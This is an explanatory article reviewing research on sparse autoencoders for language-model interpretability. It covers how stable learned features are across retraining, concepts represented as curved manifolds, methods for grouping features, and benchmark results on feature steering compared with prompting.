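Someone who names a feature also assumes it would reappear if they retrained the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 Top-K autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. For each of the 16,384 features in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature pointing within about 46 degrees of it, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

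About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. Switching off stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

Automatically generated descriptions of the unstable features also differed from those of the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. In other words, many unstable features respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%.

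The unstable features from one run mostly lie in a limited part of the space, and the main directions of that part also account well for the unstable features of other runs. Different runs therefore find much the same region but divide it into different features, which is the rotation problem confined to one part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

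Real models fit this pattern less closely. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively occupy around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, which is far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

Even when two training runs learn similar directions, they can activate different features on the same text. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, different sets of features can add up to nearly the same activity. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some sets of directions, two encoders can be equally accurate and still activate different features, and they compare this with the 2019 impossibility result. In Pythia-160M, matched directions from two Top-K runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features that either run activated on a given token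 were active in both.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that the features are nearly unique if reconstruction is good, features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the combinations are varied enough. Allowing features to take negative values, so that one feature can cover both a direction and its opposite, raised the overlap on Pythia to 63%. A more flexible encoder raised the overlap to nearly 100% on artificial data but gave only 38% on Pythia, although reconstruction improved. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution on Pythia.

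Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that a language model's activity is made up of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to one with 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

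Their tests varied size and data instead of the seed, so their results do not contradict those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Both teams found that common features are the most likely to reappear. An autoencoder's size also affects whether a feature's label fits. One feature in a smaller autoencoder responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, so the label "transform" would have described a spelling more than a concept. The largest autoencoder had separate features for these.

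Autoencoders with more stable features can still give less selective control. In the tests on GPT-2, autoencoders with the ReLU penalty were by far the most stable, with under 1% of features unstable, though they reconstructed the activity less accurately. In the steering study, the same type had some of the lowest selectivity.

### Concepts as curved surfaces

All these comparisons assume that a concept is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts are instead curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model, sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, a year, a temperature or a colour. In the model's representations, the days of the week formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-like surface on which hue runs around in a circle and lightness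 varies separately. This is much closer to how people describe colours than red, green and blue values are, perhaps because the model learned from human writing.

The position of the model's activity on a surface also affects what the model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the activity from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly.

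A sparse autoencoder can represent such a surface in two ways. A small group of features can act as coordinates for the whole surface, all active everywhere on it. Or each feature can cover one patch, such as a single day, so that the features tile the surface. On Llama, the autoencoders did something in between, using many partly redundant features. To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

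This would explain several of the earlier findings. A surface can be tiled in many ways, so different seeds can produce different tiles that work equally well. A concept spread over ten features may be a single surface divided into ten pieces. Steering one feature pushes the activity in a straight line, off the surface and into a region that real text never produces. If the days of the week lie on a circle and one feature marks Wednesday, setting that feature to five times its maximum moves the activity far outside the circle.

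When each sparse autoencoder feature covers a small region of the representation space, features match some words better than others. A single feature could match "Wednesday" or "red" well, but none matches "paler", because that word describes a change in position that starts from a different point for every colour.

However, curvature probably explains only part of the trouble with steering. Bhalla and colleagues found their surfaces by varying quantities that they already expected to be continuous, and they leave open whether "manifold" is the right term. In the study of generated sentences, voice and tense had only two values each, with no obvious curve between them, and the autoencoders still failed to give selective control.

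If a concept is spread over several features, someone has to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues do this by recording which features are active together. With sᵢ = 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, they fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active and Jᵢⱼ for its direct link with another feature. Coordinates for the same surface tend to be active together, so J is positive. Separate tiles exclude each other, so J is negative. Both kinds of strong link suggest that two features belong to the same concept. The directions themselves were a poor guide, since neighbouring tiles need not point the same way. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, but Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the links.

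### What they are good for

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, provided the strongest practical case against sparse autoencoders. Researchers steer a language model towards a concept while it responds to instructions, and another model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. Simple alternatives outperformed sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

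In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the earlier test had been unfair to the autoencoders. That test relied on descriptions of the features written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, through Gemma-2-9B and looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts. They removed features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

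On several forums the steered responses scored about as well as the earlier results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still below prompting. The LoRA scores came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, so the comparison is not fully direct. The tags also seem to have been easier for the model to work with, since prompting improved too. But the gap between autoencoders and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that many features did control what their tags described.

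This result is encouraging for autoencoders, but much of the improvement came from human labels. The features already existed, and part of the earlier failure came from not naming them correctly. The benchmark also tests only one concept at a time. A response can be fluent, relevant and about baseball even if its tone or tense has also changed, so the result doesn't establish whether steering can change one concept without affecting others. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

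Together, these results favour using supervised methods for concepts that someone can name in advance, and autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody has listed. With their grouping method, Bhalla and colleagues found a surface they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They also mention a study that used autoencoders to suggest possible biomarkers from a model of epigenetic data.

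A convincing description is not enough to confirm such a find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, automatic descriptions of the features could still get high scores, but few of those features reappeared when they retrained the autoencoders with another seed. Retraining is therefore an easy first test. A more demanding test is to change the feature and check whether the model's output changes as expected from the description.

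Developers still use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new "turn-averaged" version. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its internal activity directly into readable text, using what the company calls natural language autoencoders. Whole sentences can express things that a list of separate features handles badly, such as "slightly paler than before". But because these descriptions are already in words, it is easier to forget to check whether the words are right.
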